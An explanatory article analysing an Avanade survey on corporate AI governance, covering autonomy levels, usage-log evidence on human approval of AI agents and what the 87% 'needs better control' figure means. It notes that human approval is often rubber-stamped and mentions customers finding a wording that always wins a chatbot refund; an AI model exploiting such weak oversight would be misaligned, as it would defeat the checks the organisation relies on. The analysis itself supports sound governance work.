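# The November 2026 survey in which 87% of business decision-makers wanted better control of AI

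## The survey and its main figures

In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers (managers and executives) at large companies, 87% said their organization needs a better way to approve, monitor and control artificial intelligence (AI). More than half said the AI their teams use can act without routine review or human approval. The market research firm Vanson Bourne ran the survey, and the technology consultancy Avanade published it in November 2026 as *Build Beyond Limits: AI Reality Report*.

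On 6 November, the cybersecurity news site Help Net Security published *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), which presented the two figures side by side as signs of an AI governance gap. AI governance means the rules, roles and technical measures an organization uses to decide what its AI may do and to check what it does. A bank's might include a rule that no system may refuse a loan by itself, a named employee who is responsible for the system, and software that records every decision for later review. A governance gap is the difference between the control an organization needs over its AI and the control it has.

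### Avanade and Vanson Bourne

Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting companies, and Microsoft founded Avanade in 2000. Avanade described Accenture as its majority owner in an older press statement. Avanade helps other companies choose, install and run Microsoft technology, including cloud computing, data analytics, cybersecurity and AI. It has 60,000 staff in 26 countries, according to Microsoft's undated company profile *Avanade/Accenture*.

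Avanade's leadership has ties to both of its parent companies, Accenture and Microsoft. Accenture's *Chris Howarth Appointed as CEO of Avanade* (2026), dated 3 February, announced that Howarth would take over as chief executive after more than 28 years at Accenture. He also kept responsibility for the overall relationship with Microsoft. His predecessor left for a post at Microsoft, and an Accenture executive chairs the board. When the press quotes Avanade's chief executive on the state of corporate AI, it is quoting someone whose job is to sell Microsoft-based services, including AI, to the more than 7,000 clients Avanade says it has.

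One of Avanade's newer products is a platform on which mid-sized companies can deploy AI agents (*Avanade Releases Agentic Platform to Drive Productivity, Growth, and ROI*, Enterprise AI World). An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. While a chatbot can tell an employee how to claim travel expenses, an agent can read the receipts, fill in the form and submit it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that in the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. So by the time Avanade published its survey, who approves and watches an AI system's actions was a practical question for many big companies.

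Vanson Bourne has done research for the technology industry since 1999. Its *Our story* describes services built around the needs of technology vendors and public relations agencies. *Our B2B market research services* offers these clients research that will "enhance their marketing end-to-end". *Big tech. Bold insights*, the firm's sales page for agencies, promises data to back a client's ideas and support its messaging.

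In the usual arrangement, a company that wants a survey pays for it and works out the questions with the research firm. The research firm finds people to answer, runs the survey and analyses the results, and may also write and design the report. The company then publishes the findings under its own name and tells journalists about them. Vanson Bourne quotes one client, a marketing director at the software company Nexthink, who praised the firm's help with survey design and the chance to adjust the approach after seeing early results. Work of this kind can be careful and honest, but it begins with a client's wish to have something to talk about, and that wish shapes which questions get asked.

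Vanson Bourne advertises two sources of survey respondents, a worldwide network of business people, from technical staff to top executives, and a separate community of technology experts that it runs itself. Pogorelec did not report which of these supplied the 3,600 responses.

### Whom the survey questioned

The respondents worked in 11 markets, according to Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026), a Philippine article on the same report (APAC is short for Asia-Pacific). Pogorelec grouped the markets into North America; Europe, the Middle East and Africa; and Asia Pacific and Japan. Asia-Pacific supplied 1,400 of the 3,600 respondents, or 39%, leaving 2,200 for the other two regions together. Each market had about 330 respondents on average, enough for a rough national figure. The regional balance matters more for the headline numbers, because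 answers from Asia-Pacific make up nearly two-fifths of every worldwide percentage unless Avanade adjusted for it.

Every respondent's company had more than $500 million in annual revenue. The companies belonged to seven sectors, including financial services, healthcare, manufacturing and retail. The survey included no small firms, so its results don't cover the many businesses that use AI without a compliance department or anyone whose job is to approve new tools.

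Most respondents to this survey of "large companies" came from the smaller of two size bands. Pogorelec reported that 90% of respondents at companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion saw a need for better control, compared with 70% at companies above $5 billion. If *x* is the share of respondents from the smaller band, the overall figure of 87% gives 90*x* + 70(1 − *x*) = 87, so *x* is 0.85. Because all three percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 80% to 90%, and the calculation assumes that Avanade counted each respondent equally. Avanade called companies of this size "mid-market" in a 2025 report on a survey of 4,100 decision-makers, and they are the sort of customer for whom it built its agent platform.

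The respondents' seniority is less clear. Lagonsin (2026), who reported the early results in October in *Avanade urges firms to use AI to remake business models*, called them "senior business leaders". The November coverage used the broader term "business decision-makers", and Pogorelec quoted a mid-level manager at a Canadian healthcare company. The difference matters because a chief information officer may know which controls apply across the whole company, while a mid-level manager knows the tools their own team uses and may never have seen the company's register of AI systems, if it has one. Pogorelec noted that the figures on unsupervised AI came from managers describing their own teams.

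### Two messages from one report

On 8 October 2026, about a month before the full report, Lagonsin covered Avanade's launch of "Build Beyond Limits", which Avanade called a new position on how companies should use AI. With the launch, Avanade released preliminary findings from a survey of "more than 3,000" leaders. These findings were about investment and operating models rather than control. Of the leaders surveyed, 73% believed that too much AI investment still goes to incremental gains, meaning small improvements to existing work. Only 17% had fundamentally redesigned their operating model, which is how a company organizes its people, processes and technology, around AI.

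The campaign centered on a distinction between AI "on" the business and AI "in" the business. A company has AI on its business when staff use assistants and automation to do their existing work faster, and in its business when it rebuilds workflows, products and services around the technology. Ben Beath, Avanade's newly appointed chief AI officer, told Lagonsin that most organizations were still at the first stage, and that this stage was valuable but unlikely to give a lasting advantage. Avanade's example of the second was its work with Reuters Imagen, a video management platform for broadcasters and sports organizations. The new system analyses and labels live and archived footage, picks out key moments and produces highlights in near real time, so customers can publish clips during a match.

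The full report kept this theme, at least in the version that reached Asian readers. On 6 November, Gadgets Magazine reported in its headline that 79% of respondents in Asia-Pacific thought AI spending was too incremental. The 17% figure also appeared again. On the same day, Pogorelec's article for security professionals based its headline on the answers about approval, monitoring and control, and left out both the 73% and the 17%.

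Pogorelec quoted Howarth as saying, "There is a dangerous gap opening up between AI confidence and AI reality." Howarth attributed the problem to most organizations using AI to improve a business model that AI ought to replace, rather than to confidence or ambition. This is a complaint about timid use of AI. It relates to the same issue as the 73% and 17% figures, and the quoted remarks don't mention approval or monitoring. Readers will naturally take the "dangerous gap" to be one in governance, however, because the quotation appears under a headline about weak controls.

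The two messages can both be true, since a company may be unadventurous about what it uses AI for and careless about what it lets AI do. They are in tension as advice, however, because a company that rebuilds its core operations around AI, as Avanade advises, will have more at stake whenever a system acts wrongly and nobody notices. The governance theme came from the survey, not from Help Net Security. The survey asked about control, as well as where companies invest in AI, what holds them back, which tools staff use without permission and what problems have followed from moving fast. The press supplied the emphasis on governance and the name "governance gap".

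The wording of the questions is known only from press accounts, which do not always agree. Lagonsin reports that 17% of leaders have fundamentally redesigned their operating model around AI, while Gadgets Magazine reports that 17% have fundamentally reshaped how their teams operate. A department head could truthfully claim to have reshaped how a team operates at a company that has never tried to redesign its operating model. One or both journalists may have paraphrased, and without the questionnaire it is impossible to tell which version respondents saw. The same uncertainty applies to the two headline results, where adding or removing a word, such as "routine" before "review" or "better" before "way", could change what a yes means.

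The coverage also does not mention quotas, the targets a research firm sets for how many people of each country, sector or rank it will question. It does not give fieldwork dates either, although the October launch narrows them down, because Avanade had more than 3,000 responses by 8 October 2026. It is uncertain whether the remaining responses arrived later or "more than 3,000" was a loose way of writing 3,600.

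### The five kinds of AI

The survey covered five kinds of AI. For each kind, between 54% and 59% of respondents said that their teams' systems can act unsupervised. Some of the names are trade terms that an outsider could easily misunderstand.

*Conversational AI and virtual agents* are systems that hold a dialogue with a person in text or speech, such as the assistant that answers questions on an airline's website or the automated voice on a bank's telephone line. "Virtual agent" is an older term from customer service, where an agent is the person who takes the call. Some virtual agents only answer questions, while others are AI agents that carry out a series of actions, such as rebooking a flight and refunding the difference.

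*Standalone generative tools* produce new material on request, typically text or computer code. "Standalone" presumably means that they are not built into another product, such as a word processor. For example, an employee might paste notes into such a tool and ask for a draft report.

*Predictive analytics and machine learning* covers systems that find patterns in past data to estimate something unknown. Machine learning is the general method, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, and predictive analytics applies that method to produce forecasts and scores. A retailer might use it to estimate next week's demand for umbrellas, and a card company might use it to flag a payment as probable fraud.

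*Robotic process automation* is software that follows written rules to repeat fixed office steps, such as copying invoice data from an email into an accounting system. It involves no physical robot. Basic versions don't learn or make judgements, and many engineers would hesitate to call them AI. Companies were using the software long before the current generation of chatbots.

*Natural language processing* is the broad field of getting computers to handle human language. In business it often means sorting emails by topic, pulling names and dates out of contracts, or judging whether a customer's review is favourable.

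These categories overlap. A modern customer service assistant uses machine learning to process natural language, generate replies and hold a conversation, so a respondent could reasonably have been thinking of the same system when answering for four of the five categories. AI agents, which raise the hardest questions about approval and control, have no category of their own. A company's agents might appear under virtual agents, generative tools or process automation, depending on how the manager who answered thinks of them.

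## What it means for a company's AI to act on its own

In the survey, 59% of respondents said their teams' conversational AI and virtual agents can act unsupervised, the highest figure among the five kinds of AI covered. The figure was 56% each for predictive analytics and machine learning, robotic process automation, and natural language processing, and 54% for standalone generative tools.

Each percentage combines two different answers. As Pogorelec reports them, some respondents said that a system can act within defined rules without routine review, and others said that it can finish whole processes with no human approval. The article gives only the totals, so the 59% for conversational AI could be 50% who gave the first answer and 9% who gave the second, or the reverse. Depending on the split, most large companies may be letting software handle ordinary cases within preset limits, which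 was office practice long before chatbots, or they may have handed entire jobs to machines. Pogorelec's opening line, that corporate AI "has stopped waiting for permission", fits only the second answer, because a system that acts within defined rules already has permission from whoever wrote them.

It is also unclear whether the percentages are of all respondents or only of those whose teams use each kind of system. Pogorelec writes of 3,600 decision-makers describing the systems their teams use, which suggests all respondents, but some teams surely have no robotic process automation. If 80% of teams have it, for example, and Vanson Bourne counted the other 20% as having no unsupervised system, then 56% of the whole sample is 70% of the teams that use the software. If Vanson Bourne left out the other 20%, then 56% of the teams that use the software is only 45% of the sample.

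The results are oddly close together for technologies that differ so much. Only two points separate robotic process automation from standalone generative tools. Companies install process automation so that nobody has to watch it copy invoices, and one would expect nearly every team that has it to report that it runs unsupervised. A standalone generative tool normally produces a draft for the person who asked for it, who decides what to do with it. Teams without process automation may have lowered its figure, and some managers may have counted coding agents as generative tools. Or perhaps many respondents had a general impression of how freely AI runs at their company and gave much the same answer for all five technologies.

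### Autonomy, automation, capability and authority

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person reviewing or approving each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that depends on the model, the product's design and how the user oversees it. The same model can therefore be much more autonomous in one department than in another.

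Automation, in the narrow sense, means that a machine carries out steps people fixed in advance. A payroll program that runs every month with nobody checking it is fully automated and, by the definition above, highly autonomous, although it makes no decisions of its own. Anthropic uses "autonomy" more broadly, so that a highly autonomous agent also decides what to do and how to do it. A manager answering the survey might have had either sense of autonomy in mind, and the payroll program has high autonomy only by the definition above.

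Capability is what a system could do if people let it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An agent that can do very little can still be highly autonomous if its task is simple and well defined. One of their examples is an agent that runs constantly in the background of an application and processes large volumes of sums without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool.

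Authority is what the organization allows a system to do. It includes permissions, which set the data and systems an agent may read or change, and the decisions the agent may make with them. Suzuki, the president of Avanade's Japanese company, stressed authority more than capability in *業務効率化の先へ* ("Beyond operational efficiency"), a sponsored article in the Japanese business magazine 日経ビジネス電子版 Special. Suzuki advised companies to settle which data an agent can read, on whose behalf it acts, what it may decide, what it may overwrite and when a person takes over before putting it to work. Suzuki thought companies most often overlook the question of when a person takes over. An agent that consults staff records, judges an application and writes the result into a business system needs all of this planning, while one that only answers common questions needs little.

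A survey respondent who reports that a system "can" finish a process without approval may mean that it is able to, that the company permits it to, or that it does so every day. An accounts department might forbid its AI agent to change a supplier's bank details but leave it with a password that lets it do so. If asked whether the agent can change those details, the department's manager could truthfully answer yes or no.

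### Five levels, defined by the user's role

Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The car industry's well-known levels of driving automation descend from it. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed, which depend on what the user does while the agent works.

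| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct everything; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent together | Edit the plan, divide the tasks, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Comment, request changes, pause the work |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve important actions, supply passwords, resolve failures |
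| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log; shut the agent down in an emergency |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that gets the same request at each one, to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At level 1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports when asked. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. At level 3 the agent does the research and asks which areas to explore more deeply. The user can comment on the findings but can't edit them directly.

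A level 4 agent shows the user its plan but doesn't ask for approval. It picks the datasets itself and asks the user for a password when it needs one, or to confirm the format of the final report. At level 5, the user makes the request and later receives a finished report, and the agent deals with every obstacle itself. Only the user's role changes from level to level, while the model, its tools and the computer it runs on stay the same.

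The survey's answer about AI acting within defined rules without routine review best fits level 4. Such a system works alone until it reaches a case that the rules reserve for a person. The answer about AI finishing whole processes without human approval is closest to level 5. However, a level 5 user can give the agent no input except to switch it off, and few company systems are that restrictive. A manager could correctly report that a chatbot completes its work without approval, even if the manager could rewrite its instructions at any moment.

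A harder problem is that approval comes before an action, while review can come after it. A supervisor might check fifty of the previous day's refunds every morning. The chatbot that paid them needed nobody's approval, but its work is routinely reviewed. Its manager could choose the survey's answer about whole processes but would have to reject the one about missing review, even though the first sounds more extreme. The five levels describe a user's involvement while the agent is working, so they don't cover the supervisor's morning check.

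An AI's level also depends on who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent, so two programs could collaborate closely at level 2 with no person involved. In customer service, the user is the customer, who takes part in every exchange, while the company's staff may take part in none. To measure how much its employees supervise its AI, a company has to treat the employee as the user when it applies the scale.

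This may explain an apparent conflict between the survey and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents that researchers compiled from public information and correspondence with developers. The Index puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate websites, at levels 4 and 5. Chat agents are the least autonomous kind once in use, yet conversational AI had the highest figure in the survey. But many of the survey's conversational systems are probably what the Index calls enterprise agents, which are at level 1 or 2 while someone designs them and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. An employee who builds a customer service agent step by step has close control of it while building it, but may have very little once it is deployed.

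There are other scales of autonomy, and their levels are hard to match. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers describe and measure agents, finds that some scales grade autonomy by how an agent performs its task, some by the agent's role and some by the user's. For example, "AI as a consultant" is a fairly low level on a scale by Morris and colleagues, at which the AI contributes only when a person calls on it, but on the scale by Feng and colleagues the *user* is the consultant and the agent leads. A company that writes "consultant level" into its AI policy should state whose role it means.

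### Four systems that could earn the same answer

The danger an AI system poses depends a good deal on reversibility (whether people can undo an action), scope (how much one action or fault can affect) and predictability (how well people can tell in advance what the system will do). A high level of autonomy is not dangerous in itself. The four systems below all act within defined rules without routine review, so their managers could all give the survey the same answer.

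An invoice-matching bot compares each supplier's invoice with the purchase order. If the supplier, quantity and price match, it releases the payment. Otherwise it passes the invoice to a clerk. Anyone who reads its rules can predict what it will do. The company can usually recover a mistaken payment from a supplier it deals with every month. The main risk is a repeated error, because a rule with the wrong tax rate produces an error on every invoice until somebody notices. Mills (2026) reports in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* that AI agents now check invoices against purchase orders too. An agent may be able to process an untidy document that a bot couldn't, but its behavior is harder to predict. A manager whose company switched from a bot to an agent would give the same answer to the survey before and after the switch.

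A bank's fraud model blocks a card when a payment looks suspicious enough. Payments go through in seconds, too fast for a person to approve each block, so the bank has a good reason to let the model act alone. Staff can lift the block after a phone call, but that won't help a customer who has already missed a flight. Because the bank can measure how many blocked payments turn out to be genuine, it can predict how the model will perform across a million payments, but much less well for any one customer. The model's scope is wide, because a change to its blocking threshold affects every cardholder at once.

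A shop's chatbot grants refunds of up to $50 and refers larger claims to an employee. The limit protects the shop against one big mistake, but it doesn't cap the total. If 2,000 people learn a wording that always produces a refund, the shop can lose $100,000 without any payment exceeding the limit. Recovering the money from them would probably cost more than it was worth. The chatbot is also hard to predict, because customers can type anything and testers can try only a small part of it. A daily ceiling on refunds would protect the shop better than a lower limit on each one.

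A company might let a coding agent change the software behind a live website as long as every change first passes automated tests. Those tests can only catch the faults that somebody thought to test for. If a bad change gets through, engineers can often restore the previous version within minutes, but they can't restore a customer database that has no backup or make a published password secret again. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a ten-point scale of harm on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7, and leaking its entire source code scores 10. One agent with broad permissions could do all three in an afternoon.

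In records of real use, too, more autonomous actions can carry less risk. For its February study, Anthropic had Claude score the actions of customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for the people who requested them averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough and useful mainly for comparison, but a company that ranked its systems by autonomy alone would put the reminders above the medical records. TrustX's advice to apply stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy is sound for two agents that do the same job, but when the jobs differ, a company has to look at what each agent can damage.

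### What usage logs show

Feng and colleagues proposed testing autonomy in a laboratory. An evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks with no help. If it fails, the evaluator repeats the test with a little more involvement each time, beginning with simple approvals, until the agent succeeds. The least involvement the agent needs to succeed determines its autonomy level. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to measuring capability. It doesn't show how much freedom people give the agent at work. The best evidence of that is the record of what agents and their users did.

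Anthropic has published several analyses of such records. The February 2026 study drew on millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, researchers could follow a session from start to finish. In the interface that customers use to connect Claude to their own software, the researchers saw a much wider range of uses but only individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message.

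The median turn in Claude Code, the time the agent works without supervision before stopping, was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that greater capability was not the only cause. Users also seemed to be trusting the agent with more of what it could already do.

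Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though the company notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more intervention. If Anthropic's interpretation is right, both careless teams and teams that watch their AI closely could answer yes to the survey's question.

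To cover a wider range of uses, the researchers had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported it where there was none.

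The survey's 54% to 59% is the share of managers who said their AI can act without approval, while the 27% is the share of actions with no apparent human involvement. A team whose agent asks permission for 99 actions out of 100 still has AI that can act without approval, so the lower figure doesn't show that managers exaggerate.

In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to about ten actions by Claude on average. The average was about five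 for novices at the task and about twelve for experts, so the people best able to judge the work also delegated the most per instruction.

That division of labor doesn't fit neatly into any of the five levels. The user leads the planning, as at levels 1 and 2, while the agent does most of the work, as at levels 3 and 4. A manager who thinks of autonomy as setting goals would report that people are in charge of the coding agent, while one who thinks of it as performing steps would report that the agent works alone. The study also left out non-interactive use, in which no one exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and autonomy is probably highest there.

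Figures that Anthropic published in August give reason to doubt that human approval is a reliable safeguard. Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests probably concerned harmless routine commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they examine plans but approve permission requests with little scrutiny. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. Anthropic published these numbers to justify a new default setting, so it had a reason to make manual approval look ineffective. Still, a team that approves 97 out of 100 requests would count in the survey as one whose AI needs human approval.

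Under the new default, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, so "no human approval" no longer implies that an action went unchecked. Anthropic introduced the default on 14 August for individual and small-team subscriptions, while large organizations could at first choose whether to adopt it. Users who had set their own preference kept it. For everyone else, Anthropic's update removed most human approval of single actions. A coding team could truthfully have said in a survey in July that its agent needed permission to act and in September that it didn't, even though no one at the company had decided to give the agent more freedom.

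Logs have clear advantages over a manager's estimate. They record what happened, including approvals that people gave without much thought and settings they changed and forgot. They also show how often an agent acted alone, which a yes-or-no answer can't convey. A manager may not know any of this about the team's tools.

But Anthropic's logs cover only one supplier's models, and nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering. They don't cover a bank's own fraud model or a bot that follows written rules. They also stop where Anthropic's service ends. An agent that seems to act alone may pass its work to an employee for checking, which Anthropic acknowledges it can't observe. A manager can describe the whole process, including the rules the company wrote for the system and the consequences of a mistake. For example, the manager of the refund chatbot knows that a supervisor checks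 fifty payments every morning, which the supplier's log doesn't record.

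## What the 87% figure measures

The other headline figure, 87%, is the share of respondents who said, as Pogorelec reports the item, that the company they work for "needs a better way to approve, monitor and control how AI gets used". The article's headline refers to controls that need to work better. This is a little narrower than the item, because a company that has no controls to improve can still need a better way to control AI.

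Respondents may have been agreeing with a statement rather than answering an open question. Gadgets Magazine wrote that people in Asia-Pacific "agree" that too much AI investment goes to incremental improvements, which suggests at least part of the questionnaire took this form. If the part about control did too, the 87% may include people who agreed only somewhat and a few who agree with most statements.

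The item also combines control, monitoring and approval. Suzuki, Avanade's president in Japan, separates roughly the same three activities in the talk that 日経ビジネス電子版 Special published, saying that companies need to set how an agent behaves, keep track of what it is doing and decide when a person steps in. A company might keep excellent records of its agents' actions but have no rule about who approves them. Its manager could give only one answer for all three activities, and would probably have agreed because approval needs work. The share of respondents who want better monitoring in particular could therefore be well below 87%.

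"How AI gets used" covers what people do with AI as well as what AI does alone. An employee who pastes a customer list into a public chatbot is using AI in a way the employer may want to control, although the chatbot only answers questions. Some managers probably wanted protection against autonomous systems, and it is easy to assume they all did because the press put the 87% next to the figures on unsupervised AI. But if the percentages refer to the whole sample, 41% of respondents did not report conversational AI that can act unsupervised. At least two-thirds of this group must also have wanted better control, because the other 59% of respondents cannot account for the remaining 28 points of the 87%. Some of these managers may have had other kinds of AI that run unsupervised.

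A respondent might also have been thinking of the future. Suzuki said that many companies are testing AI agents but few use them in live operations. A manager at a company still testing agents could be satisfied with the controls on its current systems but say that it needs better ones before it uses agents in live operations.

### Five meanings of "governance gap"

Companies use the phrase "governance gap" for different things. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) used it for processes and controls that are not keeping pace with AI deployment. *Enterprises Are Deploying AI Faster Than They Can Govern It* (O'Bannon, 2026) similarly reported that only 26% of enterprises considered their governance fully aligned with the pace of implementation. This type of gap can widen even while a company's controls improve, if its use of AI grows faster.

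A manager who reports a gap could mean at least five things. For example, five insurance companies might each have an AI agent that reads claims and pays the small ones.

One insurer has no policy for its AI agent. The claims department bought the agent from a supplier and switched it on, and nobody decided how much it may pay or who answers for its mistakes. Avanade asked about policies more directly in an earlier survey of 3,000 business and IT leaders. *If you’re doing AI, do it responsibly* reports that 48% of organizations in that survey had a complete set of guidelines for responsible AI. The other 52% would include companies with incomplete guidelines as well as those with none.

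Another insurer's AI policy doesn't cover agents. Its lawyers wrote it for chatbots, so it requires staff to keep customers' data out of them and check their answers, but it doesn't specify whether software may pay a claim. Deloitte's *State of AI 2026* (2026) describes AI that reasons and acts autonomously as a source of new governance and control challenges, and rules about checking a chatbot's answers don't meet them.

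Elsewhere, an insurer's policy covers agents, but staff don't follow it. An employee is supposed to read every claim above $1,000 before the agent pays it, but on busy afternoons employees approve these claims in batches without opening them. More rules would not help this insurer much. In *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report* from Zapier, which sells automation software, 56% of leaders agreed that they struggle to apply AI governance consistently across teams, tools and workflows.

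A fourth insurer cannot see what its AI does. Three departments have bought their own agents, and head office has no list of them. The claims agent's log records each payment but not the reason for it. The policy may be sound and the staff may follow it, but the insurer has no way to check.

The controls at the last insurer work. Its auditors check 200 of the agent's payments a week, find most errors within days and correct them. The insurer has about as much control as it needs, so it has little or no governance gap. But the manager in charge would like to find errors within hours, and could truthfully agree that the organization needs a better way to monitor AI. So could the managers of the other four insurers.

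The five insurers have different needs. One has to write rules, one has to extend them, one has to enforce them, and one has to find and record what its agents are doing. The last could reasonably spend the money on something else. As a consultancy, Avanade can offer services to all five, so a broad survey item suits its purposes well enough. Such an item is much less useful to a board or regulator that has to decide what to fix.

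Narrower questions produce more varied answers. When Zapier asked leaders for their top governance challenge, most named one, but they disagreed on which it was. Keeping track of where AI is used and who owns it was the top challenge for 33%, enforcing data policies consistently for 30%, and handling approvals and exceptions without slowing work down for 19%. Each leader apparently chose one answer, since all the published shares add up to slightly under 100%.

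### From "better" to "inadequate"

The phrase "governance gap" encourages readers to infer from "87% want better controls" that "87% have inadequate controls". That inference depends on several premises, some much more plausible than others.

Respondents must have meant what they said. Most people who agreed probably did want some improvement, even if a few agreed out of habit.

They must also have known the state of their organization's controls, which is doubtful for managers who see only their own team's tools. UST's *Thinking Ahead Report 2026*, a technology company's report on a similar survey, notes that its data reflect what senior leaders believe and intend, not how their organizations actually operate. In White & Case's *2025 Global Compliance Risk Benchmarking Survey*, 13% of 159 respondents did not know whether their organization had controls to monitor its AI and ensure its reliability.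 The law firm asked this only of people whose organizations already counted AI among their business risks, so managers in general are probably less likely to know.

The figure means 87% of companies only if each respondent represents a different company. At companies of this size, several managers from the same one could have taken part. This premise matters less than the others unless many respondents shared an employer.

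The main premise is that an organization that needs a better way to control AI has inadequate controls now. The word "needs" gives this some support because it is stronger than "would like" or "could use", but "better" adds very little, since a better way may be safer, cheaper or simpler. In a separate result, 87% of respondents want faster authorization, and to some of them "better" may just mean quicker.

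A good argument for taking the managers at their word anyway is that they see failures outsiders don't. When an agent pays the same claim twice, or keeps a password it should have lost months ago, the company seldom tells anyone. Journalists and regulators don't hear about it unless a customer suffers, but the manager who had to recover the money knows. Managers also have reasons to defend their own organization, and few gain anything by describing its controls as worse than they are. On this view, a complaint from 87% of them is better evidence than any number of published policies, because managers know how well their company's intentions worked out in practice.

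But people who run good controls also want better ones, and wanting them can be a sign of competence. A bank's head of fraud prevention asks for better tools even in good years, because criminals keep changing their methods. AI products change quickly too, and a check that was adequate for last year's chatbot may not be adequate for an agent that can issue refunds. Someone who examines an agent's work every day will know of weaknesses that a manager with no controls has never considered.

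Other surveys suggest that such people are fairly common. In Creatio's *The State of Enterprise AI Adoption*, a survey of more than 600 IT and business decision-makers, 29% of organizations had fully established AI governance. If the same were true of the companies in Avanade's survey, at least 16% of its respondents would have had fully established governance and still wanted better control, because 29% and 87% add up to 16 points more than 100%. The two samples differ, so the 16% is only an illustration.

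This objection defeats the inference as it stands, but it doesn't establish how many companies have inadequate controls. Any estimate depends on how often managers at companies with adequate controls also agree with the item. Suppose every manager whose company has inadequate controls agrees. Let *p* be the share of respondents at such companies and *b* the rate of agreement among the other respondents. Then *p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = 0.87, which gives the following results.

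| Managers with adequate controls who agree anyway | Respondents whose companies have inadequate controls |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 80% | 35% |

The headline reading of the survey corresponds to the top row, which makes the hard-to-believe assumption that nobody with adequate controls wants better ones. The bottom row could be true, and it puts about a third of respondents at companies with inadequate controls, which would still be a serious problem.

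### What the related answers add

On governance and risk, an even larger share of respondents, 94%, said that further development is necessary, while 6%, or about 216 people, did not. But "further development" is an even weaker phrase than "a better way". Companies have used generative AI widely for only a few years, so few managers would say that nothing about its governance needs developing.

The question about AI security seems to have let people say how much improvement they wanted. Pogorelec reports that 30% said security needs strengthening and another 40% said "moderate". Presumably the first group chose a strong option, such as significant strengthening, and the second chose moderate strengthening. If so, 70% wanted at least a moderate improvement, and the other 30% wanted little or none, or said they didn't know. Security is only one part of governance, and the figures for the whole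 might differ, but many of the 87% may also have wanted a moderate improvement. The published total doesn't show how many did.

When the survey asked what stops companies from becoming leaders in AI, 36% of respondents put security, governance or regulatory concerns among the biggest barriers. So at least 51% of the sample wanted better control but did not count these concerns among them. Those respondents may still have thought the problem was serious, because weak controls don't slow down a company that ignores them. A manager could also have named governance as a barrier because the company already had strict rules that slowed it down.

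The 36% is also low compared with the results of a similar question in KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026). In that survey, 42% named data privacy and cybersecurity as a barrier to using AI on a larger scale, and 31% named regulatory uncertainty. Between 42% and 73% therefore named at least one of the two, depending on how many people gave both. Avanade's category is broader, because it also includes governance, yet fewer people chose it. The difference may come from the questions, since a company can use AI on a large scale without becoming a leader in it. The answers offered, and how many each person could choose, may also have mattered.

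Spending is a firmer sign of concern than opinion, although here managers reported the spending too. The most common area of heavy AI investment, reported by 47% of respondents, was security, privacy, governance and regulatory compliance. Pogorelec concluded that companies had started spending even where they did not yet have the controls. That must be true of some companies, because at least 34% of respondents reported both heavy investment in this area and a need for better control. At least 40% wanted better control but did not report heavy investment in this area. They may have been waiting for a budget, or may not have thought the need urgent enough to spend money on.

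The 47% doesn't show whether controls are weak or strong. Companies may spend heavily because their controls are poor, but a few years of heavy spending should improve them. The category also includes security and privacy, which large companies have to pay for whether or not they let AI act alone. The related answers fit a widespread, often moderate wish for improvement better than a failure of control at nearly nine in ten companies.

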